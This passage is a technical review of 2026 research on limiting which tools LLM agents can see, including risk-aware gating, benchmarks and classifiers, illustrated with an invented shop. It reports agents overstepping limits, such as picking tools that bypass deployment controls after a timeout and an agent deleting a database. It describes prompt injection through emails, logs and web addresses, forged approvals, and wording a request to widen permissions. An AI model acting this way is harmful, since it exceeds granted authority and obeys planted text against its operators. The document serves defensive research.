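CMTF shows the agent a tool that deletes files as readily as one that searches them, provided the tool comes next on the shortest path. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, June 2026) added risk to the filter and named the result Risk-Aware Causal Gating (RACG). Each tool has a contract with six parts, (*d*, *R*, *E*, *c*, *ρ*, *α*).

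| Symbol | Meaning | Example: the shop's rollback tool |
|---|---|---|
| *d* | Description | Return the checkout to its previous version |
| *R* | Facts the tool requires | The service and its previous version |
| *E* | Facts the tool produces | Release rolled back |
| *c* | Cost, always 1 in the experiment | 1 |
| *ρ* | Risk: low, medium or high | High |
| *α* | Authorisations the tool requires | An engineer has approved a rollback |

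Low-risk tools only read or check things and need no authorisation. Medium-risk tools make changes that are reversible or have little effect. High-risk tools do something irreversible, move money, or have effects that outsiders can see. Two people labelled the tools in the catalogue and used the higher risk level wherever they disagreed, for example over whether drafting an email is low or medium risk.

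Let *s* be the set of facts established so far. A medium- or high-risk tool is admissible only if

*R* ⊆ *s* and *α* ⊆ *s*

where ⊆ means that every item in the first set is also in the second. CMTF checks only the first condition. RACG also changes how the filter compares routes to the goal. For a path *π*,

score(*π*) = Σ *c* + λ × Σ risk(*ρ*)

Both sums run over the tools on the path, and the filter chooses the path with the lowest score. The risk weight is 0 for low, 1 for medium and 4 for high, and the risk penalty λ sets how heavily risk counts relative to length. The smallest whole number that makes one high-risk step count for more than two medium ones is 3, not 4 as Iyer and Babu state, but they report the same results with 3 or 5 in place of 4 once λ is adjusted to match.

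Suppose the shop could restore its checkout in two ways. A rollback takes one step and scores 1 + 4λ. Reading the metrics, adding replicas and restarting one takes three steps, two of them medium-risk, and scores 3 + 2λ. With λ = 0.5 the scores are 3 and 4, so the filter picks the rollback. With λ = 2 they are 9 and 7, so it picks the longer route.

The filter then takes the next tool or tools on the chosen path and removes any that lack an authorisation. If nothing is left, it shows the lowest-risk tool that can obtain the missing authorisation, such as one that asks the user to confirm. If no such tool exists, it shows nothing risky and reports what is missing. That report is useful, given that Microsoft's agent looked for a substitute when it had no image reader.

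### Exposure at the invented shop

Iyer and Babu define three measures for the set of visible tools, *V*:

- Attack surface, AS(*V*), is the number of tools in *V* with medium or high risk.
- Weighted attack surface, WAS(*V*), is the sum of risk(*ρ*) over all tools in *V*.
- Unauthorised exposure, UE(*V*), is the number of medium- and high-risk tools in *V* for which some authorisation in *α* is missing from *s*.

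Seven of the shop's twelve tools carry risk. Drafting a reply, restarting a replica and scaling the service are medium risk. Rolling back a release, writing to the database, failing it over and issuing a refund are high risk. Each medium-risk tool has a weight of 1 and each high-risk tool a weight of 4, so weighted exposure with every tool visible is 3 × 1 + 4 × 4 = 19.

| Situation | Risky tools in view | AS | WAS | UE |
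|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything visible, nothing authorised | All seven | 7 | 19 | 7 |
| Ticket that needs only a draft reply | Draft reply | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Outage under diagnosis | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Approved rollback | Roll back release | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The ticket row assumes that opening the ticket authorises a draft. These measures improve on counting surplus tools because they give a surplus refund tool more weight than a surplus draft, but they still have two weaknesses. First, reading always scores zero, so an agent that can search every customer's orders looks perfectly safe if somebody has labelled the search low-risk. Both the Supabase and the ServiceNow leaks began with excessive read access. Second, a general shell counts as a single high-risk tool, whatever it can do.

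The protection assumes that the agent can call only what is in *V*, which was not true of the agent that deleted PocketOS's database.

### Results on RiskGate

RiskGate, the benchmark that Iyer and Babu wrote for RACG, adds 80 tasks to the earlier 102. In each new task, a risky tool looks useful before anybody has authorised it. Twenty email tasks eventually need such a tool. Another 20 email tasks and 20 file tasks, such as summarising a message, never need one. The last 20 are calendar tasks with a risky shortcut. For the attack test, the researchers planted an instruction in the material the agent reads. They used three wordings for each of the 80 tasks, which gives 240 trials per method.

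In the main comparison, the agent was a fixed program that obeyed a planted instruction whenever it could see the tool the instruction named, so no real model could be more susceptible. The table gives exposure per step, except for UE, which is a total per task. The last column gives the over-block rate. Among tasks that need an authorised risky tool, this is the share that failed because the agent never saw the tool.

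| Method | Tasks completed | AS | WAS | UE | Injected calls that succeeded | Over-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 100% | 26.00 | 95.00 | 76.16 | 100% | 0% |
| Ten best keyword matches | 100% | 2.66 | 7.77 | 5.51 | 100% | 0% |
| Requirements met | 100% | 1.51 | 4.74 | 3.11 | 75% | 0% |
| CMTF | 100% | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 25% | 0% |
| RACG, λ = 0.5 | 89% | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0 | 0% | 50% |
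| RACG, λ = 2 | 100% | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

CMTF alone cuts successful injections from 100% to 25%, so most of the protection comes from the path rather than the authorisations. The remaining successes are all in the 20 calendar tasks, where the shortest path runs through the risky tool, and RACG's gate stops them.

The same 20 tasks evidently explain the over-blocking, since 20 of 182 is 11%. When λ is low, the search chooses the risky route because it is shorter, the gate then hides the tool, and the task stops. Iyer and Babu tried six values of λ from 0 to 4. Tasks failed at 0.5 and below, but at 1 and above the search took the longer, authorised route and completed them all. Unauthorised exposure was zero at all six values.

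Iyer and Babu present λ as a trade-off between safety and success, but on this benchmark it seems mainly to make up for a weakness in the search, which ignores authorisations when it compares paths. If the search treated a missing authorisation like any other missing requirement, it should find the longer route at any value of λ.

The researchers repeated the attack test with seven hosted models: Claude Opus 4, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, and Amazon's Nova Premier, Nova Pro and Nova 2 Lite. Every model made the targeted call in exactly 25% of trials with CMTF and in none with RACG. Under both filters, every model completed all the tasks that needed an authorised tool. RACG used about 17% more tokens, because it sometimes has to obtain an authorisation first.

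The zero is convincing because a model can't call a tool that the harness doesn't offer. The identical 25% is much weaker evidence about the models. CMTF usually shows one tool at a time, and the test forced the model to choose a tool wherever the model's interface allowed that. A model shown only the risky tool therefore had little chance to refuse. Iyer and Babu left the full list of 100 tools out of this test to save tokens, so they didn't measure how much a current model needs either filter.

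### Who can create an authorisation

RACG's protection holds only if text the agent reads can't create an authorisation. Iyer and Babu therefore divide facts into trusted and untrusted, and require every authorisation to be a trusted fact. A user's confirmation can produce an authorisation, but a tool that copies or summarises outside text must not.

The researchers tested what happens when this rule fails by letting the authorisation come from the planted text. Successful injections rose from 0% to 25%, the same as with CMTF, so the gate no longer stopped anything. The rate stayed at 25% only because the path filter still hid the other targets.

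RiskGate's own contracts show how easily the rule can weaken. In them, reading an email or a file establishes that its deletion is approved. Iyer and Babu count these reading tools as trusted because they are supposed to establish approval from verified metadata or an explicit user action, not from the text. But opening an email doesn't show that anybody wants it deleted. When an approval is missing, RACG offers the agent a tool that can supply it, so an agent with a reason to delete the email could approve the deletion by reading it.

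The danger is greater with logs, since customers can get text into them. Shah (2026), in *LogJack*, planted false repair instructions in cloud logs and found that some debugging agents followed them often and others hardly at all. Shah's remedies include read-only tools and human confirmation of every change. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes attacks in which crafted requests produced misleading telemetry, which led operations agents to compromise their own clusters. Cleaning the telemetry before the agents read it blocked these attacks without hurting normal performance.

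The rule is awkward to apply during an outage, because the evidence for a repair comes largely from logs. The shop could handle this by separating the diagnosis from the permission. "The new release caused the fault" would belong in *R*, the tool's ordinary requirements, and the agent could conclude it from logs. "An engineer has approved the rollback" would belong in *α*, which nothing in a log could set.

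The parts of an incident ticket need the same separation. Bilal and colleagues classify written policy code and signed configurations as authoritative, tickets and runbooks as advisory, and logs that users can influence as untrusted. But a single ticket may hold a customer's complaint, an agent's summary and an engineer's approval. If the gate searches the whole ticket for the word "approved", text from any of the three can open the gate. The gate should read only a field that the ticket system reserves for authenticated engineers. Google's open-incident check has a similar weakness if an agent can open the incident.

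*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter version, in which all authority comes from the user's authenticated request and no model-written text can create or widen it. On eight security benchmarks, this version had the lowest attack success in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in another 14. Performance on normal tasks fell by at most three points. The design suits a support ticket better than an outage, where the user first asks the agent to "fix the checkout" and can't yet name the repair. The engineer's later approval would have to count as a second authenticated request. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) surveys systems that track where each piece of data came from and whether it may influence a sensitive call. Iyer and Babu leave such enforcement to future work.

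An approval also has to be specific. RACG adds facts to its state but never removes them, and its filter checks whether a fact exists without looking at what it refers to. "Rollback approved" would therefore stay true after the first rollback, without identifying the service or version the engineer meant. Iyer and Babu state that RACG doesn't prevent wrong inputs to an authorised tool or misuse after a genuine authorisation. The shop could tie each approval to one service and one version, much as Hardy's token identifies the object it unlocks, and cancel the approval after use.

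Even a genuine, specific approval can rest on planted evidence. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) notes that text in a log can distort a security model's summaries and labels even when the model has no tools. An engineer who reads a distorted summary could approve a rollback that is the wrong repair, and the approval would still satisfy every condition in RACG.

### Contracts that somebody else has to write

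Iyer and Babu wrote RiskGate's tasks, contracts and attacks themselves. The over-block rate of 0% therefore shows that the filter works when the contracts fit the tasks. That fit is easier to arrange in a benchmark than in a company with hundreds of tools that keep changing.

In the companion study *Contract2Tool*, Babu and Iyer (2026) had models write the contracts instead. On average the models got only 63% to 67% of the risk labels right. With the best contracts based on documentation, CMTF showed the needed tool at 84.1% of 283 steps and no tool at 7.8%. Adding records of earlier runs raised the 84.1% to 100%, and agents then completed 98% of tasks, against 99% with the hand-written contracts. But most of those records came from successful runs of the benchmark's own tasks, so they contained the chains that the filter needed to find. If the shop has not failed over its database for a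 year, there may be no record of it to learn from.

A company could also test which tools a task needs by taking some away. Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, ran tasks in a sandbox, then reset it, removed tools and checked whether the tasks still succeeded. A model trained on these trials predicted with 88.7% accuracy whether a tool was necessary. The shop could run such trials during drills on a copy of its checkout, since a live outage can't be reset.

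The best available check on over-blocking comes from Shavit (2026), *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, which uses AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel and banking tasks built by other researchers. A model writes a plan from the user's request before it reads any outside text. The plan lists the permitted tools, limits on their inputs and the order of steps, and ordinary code checks each call against it. Shavit applied these checks to recorded runs of a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Together, they cut the attack success rate from 45.7% to 3.3%, but they flagged at least one call in 40% of harmless tasks.

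Rules about order caused the most false alarms, which is a bad sign for CMTF because it allows only the next step. Shavit did better by dropping those rules and letting the agent look up the user's own data without a check. That version blocked something outright in 8.8% of harmless tasks. It let 4.3% of attacks succeed, but that figure assumes the system also withholds calls it flagged but did not block, which would raise the share of harmless tasks interrupted to 27.6%. Having a second model review flagged calls reduced this to 21.1%.

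These rates don't apply directly to RACG, which nobody has yet run on AgentDojo. Iyer and Babu call the lack of an independent test their most important gap. A model wrote Shavit's plans, and a careful engineer might write better ones, but the contrast with 0% suggests how much RiskGate's result depends on contracts written for its tasks.

### Outages with no known path

Handling a support ticket looks much like RiskGate's tasks, because somebody can write down the steps beforehand: the agent reads the ticket, finds the order, checks the runbook and drafts a reply. In an outage, the goal is clear (a working checkout), but nobody knows beforehand which steps will lead to it.

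Suppose the contracts for restart, rollback and failover each list "checkout working" as a fact the tool produces. The shortest path is then to repair immediately without diagnosis, and the risk penalty makes the filter select the restart. If the restart doesn't help, the filter still adds "checkout working" to its facts, because it records what a tool is supposed to produce. The benchmark doesn't expose this problem because its prepared outputs always match the tools' contracts.

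If the shop instead required a confirmed cause before each repair, the contracts would have to specify which reading tool will confirm it, and nobody knows that before the agent starts reading. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, describe an incident agent as choosing its next observation from what it has just found. They add that benchmarks commonly assume a single injected fault and a known set of candidates, while real incidents can have several interacting causes, or a cause outside the map of services. If the contracts specify the log tool, CMTF hides the metrics while the agent reads the logs, so the agent can't compare the two.

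Babu and Iyer suggest adding diagnostic and fallback tools when a call fails, the facts are uncertain or the filter finds no path. In an outage, at least one of these is usually true, so the agent would usually have a wider list of tools and the path filter would protect much less than it did in RiskGate. More would depend on the authorisation gate, and a forged approval could do more damage than the 25% in the forgery test suggests.

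The gate itself carries over better because it doesn't depend on knowing the path in advance. The shop could show its incident agent all the operational reading tools throughout, and keep each risky repair hidden until an engineer approves it. The agent would also need a low-risk tool for proposing repairs whose tools it can't see. The agent would still have to wait for an engineer, but over-blocking would no longer depend on someone's guess about which repair comes next.

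Zhao and colleagues audited 22 systems and found that only two could make changes, neither of which had been through a controlled test of outcomes in production. For agents that make changes, they recommend a library of reversible actions with contracts that a program can check, including conditions that show whether an action worked. RACG's contracts have no such conditions. In the shop's version, a rollback could produce only "release rolled back", and the monitoring system would have to produce "checkout working" once the error rate had stayed low for several minutes.

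## Letting the model or a classifier choose the tools: three studies

RACG needs someone to write a contract for every tool, and Cloudflare's design needs a person to approve a template for every kind of task. A company could save much of that work by letting a language model judge what each task needs. The agent could do this itself whenever it picks a tool, a separate filter could do it at each step, or a classifier could do it once by reading the request. Three 2026 studies each examine one of these arrangements.

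*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) found that about 30% to 33% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the programming interface to Microsoft's office services, can be done with more than one minimal set of permissions. The alternative sets always authorise different operations, so the principle of least privilege doesn't determine which one the agent should get. For Google's services the share was 3.2%. The paper recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the access.

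### Agents that take the stronger tool

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested whether agents choose a weaker tool when it would do the job. Their benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 invented tasks, each with six tools, any of which can finish the task. Three tools stay within ordinary permissions. The other three have more authority, reach further or skip a safeguard. In one example, the user wants a production service returned from version 2.4.1 to 2.4.0. The agent can trigger a rollback in the deployment pipeline or push the old version straight to the cluster, bypassing the usual controls.

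The first call to each weaker tool fails with a temporary error, such as a lost connection, but the second call works. The stronger tools always work. A run counts as over-privileged if the agent uses a stronger tool within five turns, before trying every weaker tool.

Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of tasks. The rates ranged from 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for the small model Qwen3-8B, with GPT-5.2 at 9.7%. All eleven are older than the best models available at the end of 2026.

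Errors caused much of the use of stronger tools. GPT-5.2 began with a stronger tool in only five tasks. In 13 tasks it switched to one after a single weaker tool had failed, and in 35 it switched after two had failed. This is worrying for incident response, because tools often time out when the system behind them is failing. DeepSeek-v3.2 also had its highest rate, 46.4%, on infrastructure tasks. But in a later run of the same benchmark on eight models, the average rate was 30% on infrastructure tasks and 27% on all tasks, so the errors probably matter more than the kind of work.

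### Instructions, labels and training

Yang and colleagues told the agent to prefer minimal permissions and to retry at the same permission level before escalating. This helped, but less after several calls had failed. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, compared a similar instruction with a label on each tool, such as "administer, cost 9/10". They also counted how often the agent used a stronger tool at any point, which the original measure leaves out.

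| Model | What the agent was given | Stronger tool while a weaker one was untried | Stronger tool at any point | Finished with weaker tools only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | Nothing extra | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | Nothing extra | 5.7% | 16.0% | 50.9% |
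| GPT-5.2 | Instruction | 1.5% | 4.8% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | Both | 0.0% | 2.4% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Nothing extra | 1.5% | 7.9% | 11.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Instruction | 0.7% | 2.0% | 30.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Both | 0.9% | 3.3% | 20.0% |

On Qwen3.5-397B and several other models, labels alone mostly delayed the agent's use of the stronger tool. The agent tried all three weaker tools, got three errors and then used the stronger one, although a retry would have worked. The instruction worked better, presumably because it mentions retrying.

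Irrelevant notes about response times, used as a control, didn't reduce over-privileged choices on any model, so the content of the labels mattered. On two small models, the labels kept most of their effect even when 30% of their values were random. Labels can therefore contain some errors and still work, but an agent will also follow a wrong label, so a company should write the labels itself rather than accept them from the tool's supplier.

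Claude had low rates, but without the instruction it also completed only 20% of the tasks, because it usually tried each weaker tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. That is good behaviour on a support ticket, but in an outage it leaves the checkout broken until someone reads the report. It is still better than bypassing the deployment controls because of one timeout.

Training an agent to refuse harmful requests doesn't stop it from choosing tools with more privilege than it needs. When Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way, its score on a test of harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at reducing over-privileged choices worked much better, lowering Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.0% with little loss on general tests.

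The training and test tasks didn't overlap, but in both, a weaker tool fails once and then works. The model may partly have learned that a second call always succeeds. In a real outage the weaker tool may stay broken, and an agent that keeps retrying it wastes time. Even after training, more than a quarter of the runs were over-privileged, so the shop would still need a limit outside the model. Parkinson and colleagues reach the same conclusion about labels and instructions.

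### AgenTRIM: a filter at each step

*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) moves some of the choice of tools outside the agent. Before the agent goes into service, a program reads its source code and lists the tools. It then writes a request meant to trigger each tool, runs the agent and checks the record for whether the agent called that tool. In tests with a pool of 20 tools, this method found 99.7% of the tools an agent had and listed none that didn't exist. When a model's assessment replaced the recorded run, the figure fell to about 82%, and the list included some invented tools.

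The inventory is much weaker when a tool isn't in the code, for example because it comes from an outside MCP server. When the researchers deleted half of the 20 tools from the list, a further search recovered only about a fifth of the missing ones, but it recovered nearly all of them when given a list of names to check. A company that wants a complete inventory therefore still has to track which servers it has connected.

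The program also rewrites each tool's description based on what the tool did in the test run. Suppliers can word a description to attract an agent, for instance by claiming that experts praise the tool. Agents choosing among six equivalent tools picked the one with such wording much more often than chance. After the rewriting, the rate fell towards one in six.

A model then labels each tool high-risk if it changes something and low-risk if it only reads. While the agent works, AgenTRIM narrows the tools at each step and records the task's progress. A second model checks each high-risk call against that record. If planted text gets into the record, it could presumably mislead this check too.

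The main test used AgentDojo and a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. The figures are averages of five runs.

| Defence | How it works | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All tools stay available | 71.1% | 60.4% | 24.3% |
| Tool filter | The model picks its tools once, before it reads outside text | 62.8% | 56.9% | 4.6% |
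| Injection detector | A classifier scans what the tools return | 40.6% | 26.8% | 5.0% |
| Delimiters | Markers set off what the tools return | 69.8% | 61.2% | 15.4% |
| Repeated prompt | The harness repeats the user's request after tool results | 78.5% | 70.5% | 11.9% |
| AgenTRIM | A filter at each step, with a check on high-risk calls | 77.1% | 69.2% | 2.3% |

Choosing the tools once lowered task success by about eight points, while choosing them again at each step did not lower it. This fits the earlier worry about fixing access before anyone knows what a task will need. But the comparison isn't clean, because AgenTRIM also has the progress record, and task success dropped significantly without it. The researchers saw agents call the same tool repeatedly, and the record lists what they have already done. Repeating the user's request, which involves no filter, did slightly better on task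 success.

AgenTRIM was weakest on the tasks set in Slack, where 12.7% of attacks succeeded, against 4.0% for the simple tool filter. Most of AgenTRIM's failures there came from a single planted instruction to visit a web page, which worked about half the time. The tool for fetching pages counted as low-risk because it only reads, but a web address can carry data out of the company. Betser and colleagues acknowledge that reading tools can be high-risk where records are confidential, and suggest that each organisation set its own labels. When they labelled every tool low-risk, many more attacks succeeded, and when they labelled every tool high-risk, the agent completed far fewer tasks.

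AgenTRIM roughly doubles the cost of a task and makes it take about 1.85 times as long. On AgentDojo, tasks took around nine seconds instead of five, a difference a support customer wouldn't notice. If the same ratio held during an outage, a 15-minute diagnosis would take almost 28 minutes.

### A classifier that reads the request

Noyan (2026), in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, would settle the agent's access before it starts. The design has three parts:

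- A role ceiling is a fixed list of the permissions that an agent working for a given department may ever hold.
- A task classifier reads the request and predicts which of 15 permissions it needs. It demands more confidence before granting a high-risk permission than a low-risk one.
- A set of forbidden combinations removes permissions that are dangerous together, such as reading the database and sending external email.

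The agent gets a permission only if all three parts allow it. An engineering agent asked to summarise a page on the company wiki could read only the wiki, although its ceiling contains twelve more tools. The classifier is separate from the agent, so a misled agent can't widen its own access.

The forbidden combinations apply Willison's "lethal trifecta" as a rule, but they are coarse. One of them stops an agent that reads the database from making any web request, so it would also stop an incident agent from querying the database and then notifying another internal system. Noyan points out that the rules would have to distinguish internal addresses from public ones.

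To train the classifier, Noyan built a set of 600 invented requests to six departments of a fictional software company. One run of a language model wrote the requests without seeing the list of permissions, and another labelled each request with the minimum permissions it needed. In the first version, there were 46 cases where a plausible request needed something outside the department's ceiling. For example, engineers receive email from outside the company, but their ceiling didn't let an agent read it. Noyan widened some ceilings and changed the policy elsewhere, which left three such cases.

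A company could use this method to find over-blocking before it affects anyone. However, the method covers only the kinds of requests the model can generate, and outages that nobody anticipated are the most likely to need an unlisted permission.

Noyan then labelled 60 of the requests by hand and compared these labels with the model's. The model had granted 1.3% of the permissions that a request didn't need and withheld 8.1% of those it did. After Noyan reviewed the disagreements, these rates fell to 0.2% and 4.4%. The lower rates may understate the model's errors, because Noyan had written the human labels and read the model's reasons before judging the disagreements. All these rates are for the model that labelled the data, as the classifier itself hadn't yet been trained.

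The person and the model agreed much less often, 60% of the time, on whether the data in a request was of low, medium or high sensitivity. Any filter that relies on a model for such ratings may therefore be unreliable.

### Two errors that accuracy hides

After the review, Noyan's labelling model was right on 98.8% of individual decisions to grant or refuse a permission, but it got the complete set of permissions right for only 85% of requests. Most requests need two to four of the 15 permissions, so most decisions are easy refusals. If every request needed three, a program that refused everything would be right on 80% of decisions.

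The same thing happens when a classifier has to tell outages from tickets, because outages are rare. Suppose the invented shop tries three classifiers on 1,000 tasks, of which 980 are tickets and 20 are outages.

| Classifier | Tickets called tickets | Tickets called outages | Outages called tickets | Outages called outages | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls everything a ticket | 980 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 98% |
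| Cautious | 972 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 98% |
| Generous | 960 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 98% |

All three have the same accuracy, but the first withholds the repair tools in every outage and the third never withholds them. However, the third also gives 20 agents reading customers' messages the tools to restart and roll back the checkout.

Each error also causes some of the other's harm, because the shop's two templates contain different tools. An agent that mistakes an outage for a ticket can search customers' orders and issue refunds, though it doesn't need to do either. If it mistakes a ticket for an outage, it can't look up the order to answer the customer's question.

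The shop should choose between the classifiers by what each error costs. Let *p* be the probability that a task is an outage, *W* the cost of withholding the repair tools in an outage, and *E* the cost of exposing them on a ticket. Giving the agent the outage template has the lower expected cost when

*p* × *W* > (1 − *p*) × *E*, or equivalently *p* > *E* / (*E* + *W*)

If withholding the template and exposing it would do equal harm, the shop should grant it when an outage is more likely than not. If withholding it would do 49 times as much harm, the shop should grant it whenever the probability of an outage is above 2%.

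One threshold for the whole template is still too crude. Exposing the metrics does little harm, so the agent could have them on slight evidence, while exposing the database failover could do great harm. Noyan's stricter threshold for high-risk permissions follows this logic, but Noyan also argues that wrongly withholding a permission is in principle the better mistake, since it only makes the agent worse at its task. That is reasonable when the task is summarising a wiki page, but in an outage the high-risk tools are often the ones that end the harm, so *W* is high for the same tools that have a high *E*.

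If an engineer has to approve every rollback, showing the rollback tool to the wrong agent does much less harm. This lowers *E*, so the shop can set a lower threshold without taking on much more risk.

The classifier also has to decide at the start, when it has the least information. In Noyan's example of a production incident, an agent seems at first to need only the ticket. After reading it, the agent finds that it also needs the source code, and then that it has to run code to reproduce the bug. A classifier that sees only the first message has to either withhold those permissions or grant a wide set for every vague request.

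Checking each action just before it runs also lets some errors through. Anthropic has a two-stage classifier that does this for a coding agent, and *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) notes that it missed 17% of 52 actions selected as examples of overeager behaviour. Because of that selection, the miss rate in ordinary use may be quite different.

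### Wording a request to get more

The threshold calculation assumes the classifier's mistakes are accidental, but the person who writes the request can cause them on purpose. A customer could open a ticket that reads, "Checkout is down for everyone since the last release, please roll it back." A classifier that works from the text would probably label this an outage. The agent would then have access to the repair tools while reading a ticket that asks it to use one. An honest customer might write much the same thing when only their own card has failed.

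A low threshold makes this easier. If the shop grants the outage template at 2%, a few alarming words will be enough.

Noyan acknowledges that anyone who can influence the task description can widen the grant, at worst up to the role ceiling, excluding any forbidden combinations. The ceiling is a good defence at the support desk if support agents are never allowed to roll back a release. It protects engineering less, because the same ceiling has to cover both routine requests and outages. An agent started by an alert may have no department. Noyan suggests giving such agents their own ceiling but leaves them out of the threat model.

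Surapani and colleagues describe the same weakness in systems that derive permissions from a natural-language task, since a manipulated prompt can lead to broader permissions than the user intended. Like Zhang and Zhang, they warn against access rules that rely on facts supplied by the model the rules govern.

The paging system, which alerts the on-call engineer, can supply a fact that doesn't depend on anyone's wording, as long as its pages come from a fixed alarm like the one suggested earlier for opening incidents. The ticketing system can similarly supply the channel a request came through, the customer's verified account and the order concerned.

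The shop could let these signals choose the template and use the classifier only to remove tools from it. Anything that arrives through the customer portal would get the ticket template, however alarming the text. A page would get the outage template, and the classifier might then remove tools that the alert makes irrelevant. A misled classifier could still remove a useful tool, but it couldn't add a repair tool to a ticket.

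Some faults, like the double charge that forty customers reported, may show up in tickets before they trigger an alarm. The classifier should then be able to page an engineer, who can start the outage agent. This adds a few minutes, but ticket text alone never grants access.

### Measuring a filter

A company comparing such filters needs to measure more than accuracy or the number of blocked attacks. Surapani and colleagues list several measures besides the false denials, delay and user burden mentioned with Cloudflare's design. The table applies these additional measures to the shop.

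| Measure | On tickets | In outages |
|---|---|---|
| False denials | Tickets passed to a person because the agent lacked a tool | Minutes lost before somebody supplied the missing tool |
| Delay | Seconds added to each reply | Minutes added to the diagnosis and the repair |
| User burden | Approvals per hundred tickets | Approvals the engineer on call has to give while busy |
| Authority an attacker could reach | A refund on the customer's own order | A restart, or a rollback if an engineer approves it |
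| Authoring effort | Hours spent on the template and its updates | The same, plus drills for rarely used tools |
| Audit records | Whether the log links each call to a ticket and a person | Whether it links each call to an incident and an approver |

They would also test the filter against attackers who adapt once they know how it works, and check how well it fits the company's existing identity management system. Measuring the authority an attacker could reach is especially useful, because an attack success rate counts a needless page visit the same as a deleted database.

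*Ajar* (2026) measures a filter in two ways. Sufficiency is the share of required calls that the filter allows. Over-privilege leakage is the share of unnecessary calls that it allows, weighted by how much harm each could do. Suppose a filter faces two unnecessary calls, a restart with a weight of 1 and a rollback with a weight of 4. If it allows only the restart, its leakage is 1/5, or 20%.

*Ajar* measured five defences on AgentDojo. Two had almost the same leakage but differed by 37 points in how many ordinary tasks the agent completed. The tightness of a filter is therefore a poor guide to how useful the agent remains. Leakage also varied between runs on identical input, so a filter that depends on a model may allow a call in a drill and block it in the next outage.

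False denials are hard to measure safely during an outage because each one prolongs the outage. Noyan's design has an observe-only mode for this. The agent keeps everything in its role ceiling, and the system only records the calls that the full filter would have refused. At first, the shop could enforce the filter on tickets and use observe-only mode in outages, though the outage agent would then have no protection beyond its role ceiling.

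Someone would still have to review the recorded refusals, because agents often call a stronger tool than they need, and refusing those calls would have been right. Outages are also too rare to measure false denials quickly. Even if the filter would have withheld nothing necessary in any of the shop's 20 outages, it could still withhold something necessary in up to 14% of outages, at 95% confidence. Drills would add cases much faster.
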